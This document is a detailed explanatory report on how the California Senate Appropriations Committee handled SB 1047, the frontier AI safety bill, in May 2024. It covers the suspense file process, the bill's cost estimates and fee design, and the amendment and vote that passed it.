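# The California Senate Appropriations Committee's review of SB 1047 in May 2024

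## The bill and the suspense file

On May 16, 2024, the California Senate Appropriations Committee voted 5 to 0 to amend and pass SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Five days later the full Senate passed it 32 to 1.

After policy committees approve a bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee reviews its cost to the state. The committee often stops bills at this stage. SB 1047 proposed a new state office and a public computing cluster in a year when California was short of money, so the committee's approval was not assured.

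### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Its sponsors, the organizations that backed it from outside the Legislature, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill was amended four times before the Appropriations Committee first heard it. The committee received the April 30, 2024, version. *SB 1047* (2024), a page kept by the nonprofit news organization CalMatters, includes every version of the bill.

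That version applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It was also covered if its training used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations could in 2024. Wiener told senators in April that such models would cost over $100 million to train, but the April 30 text contained no dollar threshold.

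Most of the duties fell on developers, and they began before training. A developer first had a choice: it could determine that its planned model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". To do so it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. A hazardous capability meant that someone could use the model to bring about any of the following harms, where doing so without a covered model would be significantly harder:

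- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A developer had an easier route to the exemption if its new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than a model that was already exempt or one that was too small to be covered and plainly harmless. By either route, the developer had to certify the basis for its claim to the state under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

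Before training a model, a developer without the exemption had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and follow applicable federal, state and industry guidance. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out. The protocol had to state which tests and results would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Training could not begin if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer had another chance to qualify for the exemption by testing the finished model.

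The bill also required companies running large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess what the customer meant to do with it. Both developers and cluster operators had to publish uniform prices. The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported violations to the Attorney General.

SB 1047 would have required the state to pay for the Frontier Model Division, a new office in California's Department of Technology; CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for AI research; enforcement by the Attorney General; and the handling of civil suits and perjury cases in the courts.

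### Two policy committees

Before a bill gets to Appropriations, one or more policy committees decide whether it is a good idea. SB 1047 went through two, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 0 on April 2, and the Governmental Organization Committee approved it 11 to 0 on April 23.

There was slightly less agreement than the absence of "no" votes suggests. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a legislative tracking page, lists two members as absent from the first vote, in Judiciary, and five from the second, in Governmental Organization. At least one of the Judiciary absences was a deliberate abstention, by Senator Scott Wilk, who sat on both committees and was vice chair of Governmental Organization. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Wilk told colleagues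 on April 23 that he had abstained in Judiciary because the subject was over many senators' heads. He said he had since been reading about AI and would now vote yes, because the federal government was not acting and he would "rather err on the side of safety than innovation".

The bill also changed between the two votes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the March 20 version as requiring all developers of covered models to determine before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination." By April 23, Wiener was speaking instead of a limited duty exemption, along with clearer definitions and stronger whistleblower procedures.

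In a May 8 letter to the Appropriations Committee, the Software and Information Industry Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and eight other trade groups called the new term "a distinction without a difference" (SIIA, 2024). They were right on the main point. Developers no longer had to make the determination, but those that did not or could not make it faced the same duties as before.

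The April 23 hearing was typical of policy review. Senator Bob Archuleta asked whether developers were taking security seriously enough. Wiener replied that the bill required basic safety testing, which some companies already did, and that he had turned down suggestions to require a government license before a model's release. Ben Golombek of the Chamber of Commerce objected that the standards were vague, that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and that California should wait for federal standards. A sponsor praised CalCompute as a way to give academic researchers the computing power that a few companies controlled, but nobody at the hearing asked what the bill would cost the state.

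### What fiscal review covers

The Appropriations Committee considers what a bill would cost the state. California Globe, a news site that covers state politics, estimates that about 80 percent of bills go to their house's Appropriations committee after passing a policy committee. The committee's staff write a fiscal analysis of each one, which summarizes the bill and estimates its costs. The analysis of SB 1047 is dated May 3, 2024.

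The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for the 2025–26 session require authors and witnesses to discuss only a bill's fiscal impact, unless the chair or a member raises policy. The committee's 2021–22 rules contain the same restriction, so it very likely also applied in the 2023–24 session, when the committee took up SB 1047.

In practice, letters to the committee cover more than money. The May 8 letter from SIIA and its allies covers definitions, open-source models, liability and federal law, and addresses the state's costs only in its closing paragraph, where the groups put them in the tens of millions of dollars. They also argue that a hostile climate for AI companies would drive investment elsewhere and reduce California's future tax revenue, which is partly a fiscal argument and partly a policy one.

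### How the suspense file works

The committee holds every bill above a certain cost on a list called the suspense file, then decides on all of them together. This lets it compare the bills, which it could not do if it took them one at a time.

Both sets of committee rules give the same thresholds for the suspense file. A bill goes on the file if in any single fiscal year it would have an impact of $50,000 or more on the General Fund, the state's main account, which is funded by general taxes, or on private funds. The threshold is $150,000 for special funds, which draw on particular fees or penalties. News reports often shorten this to $150,000 from "any fund", which is slightly wrong. The Assembly, the Legislature's other house, also has a $150,000 threshold, so the two houses' rules are easy to confuse.

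These thresholds are low, and an office with even one full-time employee would probably exceed the first. The committee also counts "cost pressures" and lost revenue as fiscal impact, and it ignores any income that would offset a cost. The Frontier Model Division was supposed to charge developers fees, but under this rule the fees could not keep SB 1047 off the suspense file, even if they covered all the division's expenses.

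Senate Rule 28.8 lets the committee chair send a bill straight to the Senate floor, without a committee hearing, if the chair finds that it has no significant fiscal impact. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024) for April 29, a week before SB 1047 came up, shows both outcomes. A bill on services for older Californians and one on computer models of the gas network went to the floor under Rule 28.8. The committee placed a bill on the needs of public water systems and another on tests for new teachers on the suspense file, each by a vote of 5 to 0.

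A bill that cannot use Rule 28.8 gets an ordinary hearing, where its author may present it and anyone, including the state's Department of Finance, may testify about its cost. Many authors waive their presentation. The committee then votes on whether to place the bill on the suspense file. The process is quick. In one transcript from CalMatters, Senator Anna Caballero, the committee's chair, calls for witnesses, hears none, notes that the Department of Finance has nothing on the bill, and moves it to suspense "without objection" before turning to the next. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for May 6, the day of SB 1047's first hearing, lists 99 measures, which helps explain the pace.

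Some days or weeks later, the committee goes through the accumulated bills in a single session, the suspense hearing. At the hearings of May 16, 2024, there was no debate, and members had settled most of the votes beforehand (Gillmore, 2024, *California Lawmakers Hold Hundreds of Bills in Suspense Amid Budget Deficit*, Epoch Times). Results come in a few standard forms, which the committee still used in its list for May 2026: "Do pass", "Do pass as amended" and "Hold in committee" (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

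The third of these is how bills fail without anyone having to vote against them. Under the committee's rules, a bill on the suspense file can move to the floor only if the committee or the full Senate acts, so a bill that the chair never calls for a vote stays there past the deadlines. In 2024, bills had until May 24 to leave their first house. It was also the second year of a two-year session, so a held bill could not be taken up again the next year.

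The result for SB 1047 was "do pass as amended." California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Appropriations Committees’ Actions* divides amendments at this stage into author's amendments, which the bill's author proposes or accepts, and committee amendments, which the committee imposes.

### The deficit

The number of bills that survive depends a good deal on the state's finances. On May 10, 2024, six days before the suspense hearing, Governor Gavin Newsom estimated in his revised budget that a $27.6 billion shortfall remained after the savings and other measures the Legislature had adopted in April.

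SB 1047 would have created a new office, and any new program paid for from the General Fund would have widened that gap or taken money from something else. CalMatters (2025) observed that the Appropriations chairs often cut more aggressively when budgets are bad. At the suspense hearing in May 2025, another difficult year, Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who chairs the Assembly's committee, said the state could not be "developing new offices, new agencies, new departments".

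In May 2024 the two committees together held nearly 32 percent of the bills before them, which Gillmore put at about 7 percent more than the historical average. The Assembly committee held 233 bills, or about 35 percent, and passed 435. The Senate committee held 87 of 341, or about a quarter. Before accounting for its cost or author, a Senate bill therefore had roughly a three in four chance of passing the committee. A seat on the committee did not guarantee that a member's bill would pass, since Wiener was a member and the committee held his bill to legalize some psychedelic drugs.

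### The complaint about secrecy

The suspense file is unpopular outside the Capitol. CalMatters called the hearing the Legislature's "most secretive" because the chairs decide on expensive bills with little explanation. CalBike's *Inside the Black Box of Appropriations*, a guide from a cycling advocacy group, calls the process seemingly undemocratic. Gillmore quoted a supporter of a universal health care bill that the Assembly committee had just held, who said a body meant to review costs had become a gatekeeper that "lets legislators kill bills in silence".

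That last remark carries somewhat less weight because of who said it and when, but CapRadio, a public radio station with no bill at stake, also called the process "somewhat opaque" in August 2024. The complaint is hard to dismiss because when a committee holds a bill without explanation, an outsider cannot tell whether the cost was too high or whether members disliked the policy but didn't want to vote against it publicly.

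Caballero's answer, as CapRadio reported it after that month's hearings, was that in a deficit the committee had to look for less expensive bills and, in many cases, offer amendments that cut costs. "It's an inexact process," she said, "but that's what we were trying to do." This reasonably explains why the committee holds so many bills, but not why it gives no reasons for holding them.

The better defense is that the rules guarantee the public a chance to testify before a bill goes onto the file. The 2025–26 rules also open the staff's fiscal analyses to everyone, whereas under the 2021–22 rules only committee members and bill authors could see them before a hearing. But witnesses at the first hearing can address only the bill as it then stands, not amendments that emerge at the suspense hearing, where nobody may testify.

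## What the bill would cost the state

The committee's staff reported that SB 1047 would cost the state more than $7 million to set up and more than $9 million a year after that, plus an unknown amount for the courts. They gave no estimate for the Attorney General, who would have had to enforce the law. Their fiscal analysis of May 3, which CalMatters reproduces, lists these costs:

| Item | Estimate | One-time or yearly | Fund | Source of the estimate |
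|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the Frontier Model Division and starting CalCompute | Over $7 million | One-time | General Fund | Department of Technology |
| Staff and consultants for both | Over $9 million | Yearly | General Fund | Department of Technology |
| Reviewing proposed jury instructions | Minor | Not stated | Existing resources | Judicial Council |
| Hearing civil suits and perjury cases | Unknown | Depends on the cases | General Fund, Trial Court Trust Fund | No agency named |
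| Jailing people for perjury | Potentially hundreds of thousands of dollars | Yearly | Local funds, General Fund | No agency named |

Both of the Department of Technology's figures are minimums. The staff did not specify whether the one-time money would be spent in the same year as the first $9 million. If so, the first year would have cost more than $16 million.

### The Frontier Model Division

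The Department of Technology made a single estimate for the division and the "initial stages" of CalCompute, so the analysis does not show what the division alone would have cost. The department wanted 26 positions, of which 24 were permanent and two were temporary, for program and project managers to get the division started. The rest of the money was for recruitment and outside consultants, but the department did not give a breakdown.

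The bill did not set a number of staff for the division, but the April 30 text gave it fourteen duties. Some were fairly routine, such as publishing summaries of developers' annual certifications and anonymized versions of the safety incident reports that developers had to file within 72 hours.

Other duties needed technical expertise. The division had to issue standards for preventing unreasonable risks from models with hazardous capabilities, and set up an optional scheme to accredit outside auditors. By July 1, 2026, it had to issue guidance on which models the law covered and which qualified for the limited duty exemption, and then review that guidance at least every two years.

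The division would also have to tell the Attorney General about possible violations, help the Legislature with AI bills, and draft model jury instructions for the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. One advisory committee would help the Governor decide when an AI incident justified a state of emergency, and another would advise on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The division would monitor AI risks and the market for AI models, and run confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices.

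Twenty-four permanent staff does not look excessive for these duties, especially as some of them would have worked on CalCompute. Most of the work would not have depended on how many developers the law covered, since a standard takes about as long to write for two developers as for twenty.

The department expected to have trouble hiring AI specialists. It planned to use consultants for the expertise it needed in the short term, and wanted a recruitment strategy to attract and keep specialists on staff.

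SIIA and the other trade groups that wrote to the committee on May 8 called the division's mandate "ambiguous and ambitious". They also objected that developers would have to send the division confidential documents, which the state would need to protect extremely well. They wanted developers to keep these records themselves, which would probably also have saved the state some money.

In their only general comment on the bill, the staff warned that many of the AI bills before the Legislature that year would require duplicate work and could produce inconsistent recommendations. They also listed four bills from 2019 on AI and technology policy. None had become law, and the Senate Appropriations Committee had held two of them.

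### Who would pay the fees

The bill required the division to charge fees, so in principle developers would have paid for the division. The only fee specified in the text was for submitting a certification. The bill required a certification from developers claiming an exemption for a covered model, and an annual one from developers without an exemption. The wording allowed for other fees but did not identify anyone else who might pay them.

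Under the bill, the division "shall" levy fees sufficient to cover, but not exceed, the reasonable costs of running it. The official summary describes the bill as authorizing fees, which makes them sound optional.

But a duty to charge enough would not have guaranteed that the money arrived or that the division could spend it. The fees would have gone into the Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, a special account within the General Fund. State agencies generally cannot spend the fees they collect until the Legislature appropriates them, usually in the annual budget. Some laws provide a standing appropriation, which lets an agency spend its fees each year without a new one. SB 1047 did not, so the division could have collected fees from developers without being able to spend them.

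The fees also could not have covered every cost in the fiscal analysis. The bill limited them to the costs of the section that created the division, so they could not have paid for the Attorney General's lawsuits, the courts, or CalCompute, which was in a separate section.

It was unclear whether any developer would owe a fee in the first years. Wiener, explaining the 10^26 threshold, said that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth as much. The division would have needed staff to write its standards before it had many developers to charge, or perhaps any, so the General Fund would have had to pay those staff.

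Governmental Organization Committee staff wrote that the threshold was "out of reach for all but a handful of entities". Raising the full $9 million a year from fees would require $3 million each from three developers, $1.8 million each from five, or $900,000 each from ten. The actual fees might well have been lower, because part of the $9 million was for CalCompute.

A fee of $1.8 million would be modest for the companies Wiener had in mind, at less than 2 percent of the cost of training a $100 million covered model. It would be a serious expense for a startup, but he planned to exclude models that cost less than $100 million to train, according to *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. That would have protected small companies, but it could also have left fewer developers to share a cost that hardly depended on their number.

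The committee's staff listed the department's whole cost under the General Fund without subtracting any fees, following the committee's rule of ignoring income that might offset a cost. Leaving the fees out was also sensible because they were so uncertain.

### The Attorney General and the courts

The Attorney General could bring a civil suit against anyone violating the bill's rules for developers and computing clusters. A court could then award damages, including punitive damages, to people who had suffered harm. It could also order a developer to shut a model down, or to delete it if harm had occurred or public safety was under imminent threat.

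The court could also impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for any later violation. A developer that spent $100 million on computing and other non-labor costs could face a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one. If a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability, the court could make its affiliated companies pay as well.

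A single maximum penalty would have exceeded the yearly cost of the division and the early work on CalCompute. But the state could hardly have counted on that money in its budget, because the penalties did not apply to violations before January 1, 2026, and the bill did not direct the proceeds to the division's fund.

The staff did not explain why they left out the Attorney General's costs, though any figure would have been close to a guess. The bill covered so few companies that years might have passed without a case. The first case might have been against one of the richest companies in the world, over what counts as an "unreasonable risk" from an AI model, a question with little or no precedent. It might also have settled before anyone filed suit. Assembly staff attempted an estimate in August, for a later version of the bill.

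The Attorney General would have had some control over these costs. SIIA and its allies noted that recent amendments had made lawsuits optional, where an earlier draft had required them. Wiener said he had rejected a proposal to let any member of the public sue, which would probably have produced many more cases. But the Attorney General's office would still have had work outside court, because employees could report violations to it.

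The courts' costs depended on the same unknowns. The staff estimated that running a courtroom cost about $8,300 per eight-hour day, and wrote that cases taking 50 or more hours in total would be a significant expense. Fifty hours would cost about $52,000, just over the $50,000 that puts a bill on the suspense file, which is probably why the staff chose 50 hours.

California does not fund its trial courts according to their workload, so extra cases can cause delays as well as requests for more money. The Trial Court Trust Fund, which helps pay for these courts, was already short of money, and the Governor had proposed $83.1 million a year from the General Fund to make up for its falling revenue. The staff considered only the Attorney General's suits and perjury cases. The bill also allowed employees to sue employers who had punished them for reporting a violation, but the staff did not mention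 these suits.

### Why a perjury clause counts as a local mandate

SB 1047 gave cities and counties no new duties, but its official summary describes it as a "state-mandated local program" because it expanded the crime of perjury. Developers had to make their certifications under penalty of perjury, so someone could be prosecuted for a false one. Anyone convicted might serve time in a county jail at the county's expense.

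California's constitution generally requires the state to reimburse local governments for costs it imposes on them. It makes an exception for costs that arise because the state has created a crime or changed the definition of one. SB 1047 relied on this exception, which is why the staff called the jail costs "non-reimbursable".

The committee still thought the General Fund might pay some of the counties' costs. The 2011 Realignment Act had made crowding in county jails worse, and the state had since given counties grants to deal with it. More prisoners would increase pressure for such grants, even if the state did not owe the counties anything.

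The staff's estimate of a potential cost in the "hundreds of thousands of dollars" looks too high. Keeping one person in county jail costs about $29,000 a year, so a three-year sentence costs about $87,000, and it would take three convictions every year to reach the staff's figure. The staff also calculated that four two-day perjury trials a year would cost the courts $66,400.

SB 1047 seems unlikely to have produced so many perjury cases. Only a handful of developers would have filed certifications, and perjury requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model's capabilities would not count. The estimates were probably standard calculations for a bill that extends the law of perjury, with little adjustment for how few people SB 1047 would affect.

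### CalCompute

The Department of Technology's estimate covered only the work to "define, scope, and implement initial stages" of the CalCompute cluster, using the department's own staff and outside consultants. The department gave no price for the computers, buildings or electricity.

The cost of CalCompute was hard to estimate because nobody had decided how large it would be. The bill called for a cloud platform that the project would fully own and host, along with staff to run it and help researchers use it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, consultants would study existing cloud providers and what such platforms cost, recommend a scope for CalCompute, and propose a way to decide which projects could use it.

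A cluster able to train the largest models would have cost far more than anything in the fiscal analysis. Training a single covered model, at $100 million or more, would use up about eleven years of the department's $9 million. A smaller CalCompute could still have done a lot for academic researchers, but Wiener promised that it would let startups, researchers and community groups "participate in the development of large-scale AI systems", which suggests a cluster much larger than a small university's.

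The section on CalCompute would take effect only if the Legislature set aside money for it in a budget act, so passing SB 1047 would not by itself have committed the state to building it. The Department of Technology could also accept private donations, grants and local funds for it. The section creating the division had no budget condition, which made the division a firmer commitment than CalCompute. The staff's summary of the bill mentions the donations but not the budget condition.

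### The business coalition's case

SIIA and its allies did not break down their figure of "tens of millions of dollars" or explain how they had arrived at it.

The figure is fair as a total over several years but too high as a yearly cost. By the department's numbers, the total would have passed $20 million in the second or third year and reached at least $43 million after five years. The first year would have cost a little over $16 million even under the most expensive interpretation of those numbers.

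The groups' wording encourages readers to take the figure as a yearly cost, because they introduced it by reminding readers that this was "an incredibly challenging budget year". But SB 1047 was not an urgency bill, so it could not have taken effect until January 2025, halfway through the budget year the Legislature was then planning. The groups would have had a stronger argument if they had pointed out that a working CalCompute could cost much more than the state had estimated.

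Their larger argument was that the bill would cost California future tax revenue from both AI companies and businesses that use AI. They gave no figures for this either.

Encina Advisors' *Economic Analysis* (2024), an August study on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, estimates that one "AI-related industry" generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023. The industry employed 111,259 people in California, at an average wage of $215,968.

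Encina Advisors based its estimate on an industry code that covers commercial research and development across the physical, engineering and life sciences, except biotechnology and nanotechnology. Many of the people counted have nothing to do with frontier AI. The estimate also treats every worker as a single taxpayer, which probably makes the total too high. On the other hand, it leaves out corporate taxes, and some AI developers may come under other codes.

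Even so, a small number of departures would matter. The figure works out to about $16,700 in tax per worker, so the state would lose $9 million a year if roughly 540 of these jobs, or half a percent of the industry, left. If the bill had driven away even one large AI company, the lost tax could easily have exceeded the cost of the division.

So the argument depends on whether companies would leave, and there is little evidence that they would. Encina Advisors wrote only that moving to other states "could be attractive", because those states also have technology centers and moving there costs less than moving overseas.

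The bill also gave developers less reason to leave California than the groups implied in their letter, which predicted that developers would move their training and other operations out of the state. The April 30 text defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model, wherever they were. A company that moved to Texas and kept selling its model to Californians could not have assumed that the law no longer applied to it. It is less clear how far California could have enforced the law against such a company, and some investors might have stayed away because they disliked the state's attitude.

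Wiener replied that the bill was "light touch" and would help the industry grow, partly because CalCompute would give startups access to computing power. Business groups were divided, and by mid-May the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce supported the bill. Wiener did not estimate how many new companies CalCompute would attract, nor did the coalition estimate how many existing ones would leave.

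## The two hearings, the amendment and the vote

The Senate Appropriations Committee put SB 1047 on the suspense file on May 6 after hearing one witness, and passed it without debate on May 16. The only amendment removed some of the Frontier Model Division's duties. It left in place the division itself, its fees, the Attorney General's powers and CalCompute.

### One witness on May 6

All but three of the 99 measures on the May 6 agenda were candidates for the suspense file, and their authors, including Wiener, had waived presentation. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), the Department of Finance had no file on any of the 99 and sent nobody to testify.

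That left the Department of Technology's estimate unchallenged. The department would have received the money and staff it was asking for, so the Department of Finance was the obvious body to check its figures.

When Caballero reached SB 1047, Chris Micheli supported it in one sentence on behalf of the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce. Caballero had asked witnesses to keep to the fiscal aspects of each bill, but Micheli did not mention cost. Caballero then asked for opponents, and nobody came forward.

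Randy Pollack, speaking for the International Franchise Association on another bill that morning, told the committee that registration fees would offset the cost of regulating franchise brokers. Supporters of SB 1047 could have made the same fiscal argument for the division's fees, but none did.

The opponents' silence at the May 6 hearing is a little odd, given how much they had to say two days later. SIIA's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the trade groups' letter, refers to the May 16 hearing, at which nobody could testify. The groups may have thought attending on May 6 was pointless, since the bill was going onto the suspense file whatever they said.

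Caballero moved the bill to suspense "without objection" and did not call the roll. The official record nonetheless shows a 7–0 vote, and LegiScan lists nobody as absent or not voting.

One of those seven votes was Wiener's, because he was filling in that day for Senator Angelique Ashby, who was away. The committee's agenda for May 6 lists seven members, including Wiener but not Ashby, so a 7 to 0 vote must include him. He may not have been in the room, because Caballero had opened the hearing by saying that he was still on his way. The vote shows only that no member objected to a routine step.

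The Senate Appropriations Committee's agenda for May 16 listed Ashby as a member again and no longer listed Wiener, so Wiener had no vote on the outcome.

### The suspense hearing of May 16

Caballero began the May 16 hearing by warning that the next couple of years would be difficult for the budget. She thanked her colleagues for being "prudent and reasonable" about costs and said many of them had worked hard to make their bills cheaper. She gave no other general explanation of the committee's decisions.

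She then went through the bills alphabetically by author, which put Wiener's near the end. She read out only the bills that would get a vote.

To save time, Caballero reused earlier roll calls. If all seven members supported a bill, she applied the 7 to 0 vote from a bill on packaging. If the two Republicans opposed it, she applied the 5 to 2 vote from a bill on household hazardous waste. The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024) shows that SB 1047 got its own roll call. Most bills that got their own roll call had a result other than 7 to 0 or 5 to 2.

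Caballero announced these separate roll calls before anyone had voted, so she or her staff must usually have known which bills would need them. At one point she started to apply the 5 to 2 vote to a bill on natural gas, and someone reminded her that it needed its own roll call, where it passed 5 to 1. Her announcements and the reminder support Gillmore's report that members had settled most votes beforehand.

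The committee dealt with SB 1047 quickly, even compared with the other bills that day. Caballero gave the bill's number but not its subject, described the amendment in one sentence and called the roll, and the vote was 5 to 0.

### What the amendment deleted

In the transcript, Caballero announces the motion as "do pass, as amended, for the author", to delete "specified provisions" on the Frontier Model Division. "For the author" is almost certainly a mishearing of "per the author", which she used for many other bills. The staff's addendum, their revised analysis of the amended bill, lists the change under "Author Amendments" in the version CalMatters reproduces, which confirms that she meant "per the author".

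The committee seems to have imposed no amendments of its own on SB 1047, because Caballero listed only the author's changes. For another of Wiener's bills, on transportation planning, she listed some changes "per the author" and one without that phrase. But an author's amendment can be one that the author merely accepted, so the committee's staff or chair may still have suggested it.

The addendum describes the change in a single line, as deleting "several provisions related to responsibilities of the Frontier Model Division". A June analysis by staff of the Assembly's privacy committee sets out the division's duties in more detail. Of the fourteen in the April 30 text, three had gone:

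- holding confidential meetings where developers could share ways of managing risk;
- giving the Legislature technical help and advice on AI bills when it asked;
- monitoring the safety risks of AI development and the market for AI models.

Between April 30 and that analysis, the Legislature amended the bill twice, on May 16 and June 5. The June 5 version, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), rewrote important definitions, including that of a covered model. Only the May 16 amendment had the stated purpose of cutting the division's responsibilities, so it almost certainly removed the three duties.

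The other eleven duties remained, including the safety standards, the guidance on which models the law covered, and the fees.

The amendment changed nothing for developers. The Senate's floor analysis of the amended bill describes the same covered models, limited duty exemption and duties before training. The Attorney General could seek the same penalties, and the bill still included CalCompute.

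The June 5 version marks its changes from the May 16 text. Its official summary still includes the certifications under penalty of perjury, the division's fees and the special fund that would hold them, and it marks no changes to these provisions.

The amendment did little for SIIA and its allies. It made the division's mandate slightly less ambitious, as they had asked, but did not change the definitions, the liability rules or the requirement to send the division confidential documents.

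### Whether it saved money

The addendum was also supposed to give the cost of the bill as amended. The staff wrote that the Department of Technology expected "significant one-time costs and ongoing costs" from the General Fund. Their estimates for the Judicial Council, the courts and the county jails did not change.

The department's figures of $7 million and $9 million disappeared because the staff kept the opening words of each item in their May 3 analysis and cut the explanation that followed. Their absence does not mean that the amendment removed most of the cost. The staff did not give a new estimate, so there is no official figure for what the amendment saved.

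The Senate's floor staff then copied the same four lines into their own analysis. A senator who relied on it would have seen a dollar figure for jailing perjurers, which was probably the least realistic number in the original, but none for the division.

The amendment would probably have saved little. The department's $9 million a year, which includes consultants and the early work on CalCompute, works out to $375,000 for each of its 24 permanent positions. If each of the three deleted duties had needed one position, the state would have saved about $1.1 million a year, or an eighth of the total. If each had needed two, it would have saved twice that. Either way, the bill would have cost far more than the suspense file's threshold.

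Some of the deleted work could have been expensive for its size. Monitoring a fast-moving market is continuous work that requires economists as well as engineers. Meetings between competitors need careful legal supervision, and the March version of the bill had required them to comply with state and federal antitrust law. The cost of advising the Legislature would have depended on how much advice legislators requested.

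Developers might have gained a little as well, because a cheaper division would have had a lower limit on its fees.

The amendment also made minor policy changes. The Legislature lost a source of expert advice on AI, and the state lost an office with a standing duty to watch for new risks. The division could still learn about risks from developers' certifications and incident reports, but only from companies the law already covered.

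The deletion of the advice to the Legislature fits the staff's earlier warning about inconsistent recommendations, since having one fewer body advise the Legislature was an easy way to reduce that risk. Nobody at the hearing connected the two, so it may be a coincidence.

Caballero told the audience the addenda would be online within an hour of the hearing's end, but the one-line description of this amendment did not identify the deleted duties. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary For 5/16/2024* (2024) records that the full Senate adopted the amendment the same day.

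### Five in favor and two not voting

The committee's five Democrats voted in favor: Caballero, Ashby, Josh Becker, Steven Bradford and Aisha Wahab. The two Republicans, vice chair Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote.

Sources label the two Republicans differently. The Senate's floor analysis lists them under "no vote recorded", Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) under "other", and LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) as absent. "Absent" is misleading, because Caballero said "We are all here" after the roll call that opened the hearing, and the record shows both Republicans voting on the bills just before and just after SB 1047. They very likely chose not to vote on it.

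Not voting on a bill has the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs four yes votes, a majority of the committee's seven members, however many of them take part. On May 6, Caballero had to keep the vote open on a bill with three yes votes until absent members could add theirs, and on May 16 her own bill on hydrogen passed 4 to 0. If two Democrats had also declined to vote on SB 1047, it would have failed with no votes against it.

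A no vote puts a member's opposition on the public record, where supporters and opponents of the bill can both quote it later. A member who does not vote might have doubts about the bill, be undecided, or want to avoid offending either side. Neither Jones nor Seyarto explained his choice at the hearing.

They voted no on other bills dozens of times that day, including on SB 976, a bill to protect children from social media addiction. So a general reluctance to oppose technology regulation does not explain why they had no recorded vote on SB 1047. Both had also been among the five members with no recorded vote on the bill in the Governmental Organization Committee in April.

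The Democrats' votes were less of a surprise. Caballero, Ashby and Wahab had already voted for SB 1047 in the Judiciary Committee, and Ashby and Bradford had done so in Governmental Organization. Only Becker had not yet voted on it. Four members had therefore already approved the bill's policy, which was the number it needed to pass, so it could fail only if at least one of them changed their mind because of the cost. Their votes on May 16 are weak evidence that they considered the cost reasonable, because they may have liked the bill enough to accept a high one.

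### The other AI bills

The committee decided several other AI bills on May 16. The table lists their results, which come from the transcript and, for every bill except SB 1288, also from the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 16, 2024* (2024).

| Bill and author | Main purpose | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 892, Padilla | Standards for AI services that the state buys | Passed unamended | 7–0 |
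| SB 893, Padilla | A state AI research hub | Passed unamended | 7–0 |
| SB 896, Dodd | Rules for state agencies' use of generative AI | Passed with author's amendments | 7–0 |
| SB 942, Becker | Tools for detecting AI-generated content | Passed without its Department of Technology registry | 5–0 |
| SB 970, Ashby | Review of AI's effect on court proceedings, and rules on AI-generated evidence | Held | None |
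| SB 1047, Wiener | Safety rules for the most powerful models | Passed with fewer duties for the division | 5–0 |
| SB 1288, Becker | A working group on AI in schools | Passed with fewer meetings | 7–0 |

Six of these seven bills passed. About five would have passed at the committee's overall rate that day of about three in four, so the result does not show that the committee favored AI bills. But the committee did approve some proposals for new state work on AI, even in a year of deficit. It passed SB 892, which required the Department of Technology to write a new set of standards, and SB 893, which created a new research body in the agency above the department, both without changes.

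Three of the amendments reduced the state's workload. The amendment to SB 1047 removed three of the division's duties, and the one to SB 942 removed a registry that the Department of Technology would have run. The amendment to SB 1288 reduced the number of working group meetings and allowed the group to meet remotely. These changes fit Caballero's remark about colleagues making their bills cheaper, and they are the best evidence that SB 1047 was amended to save money.

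Caballero announced the removal of the registry from SB 942 without the words "per the author", which suggests that the committee required it. If so, the committee denied the Department of Technology a registry on the same day that it allowed the department a new division. A registry sounds much cheaper than a division with 24 permanent staff, so the committee was not simply cutting the most expensive items. It may have thought that SB 1047 needed the division but SB 942 could work without the registry.

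The Republicans, Jones and Seyarto, supported all four bills that dealt with the government's own use of AI, with research or with schools. They did not vote on SB 942 or SB 1047, the two that put duties on private AI companies. Two bills are too few to establish that they withheld their votes for that reason, though it would be a natural one for Republicans.

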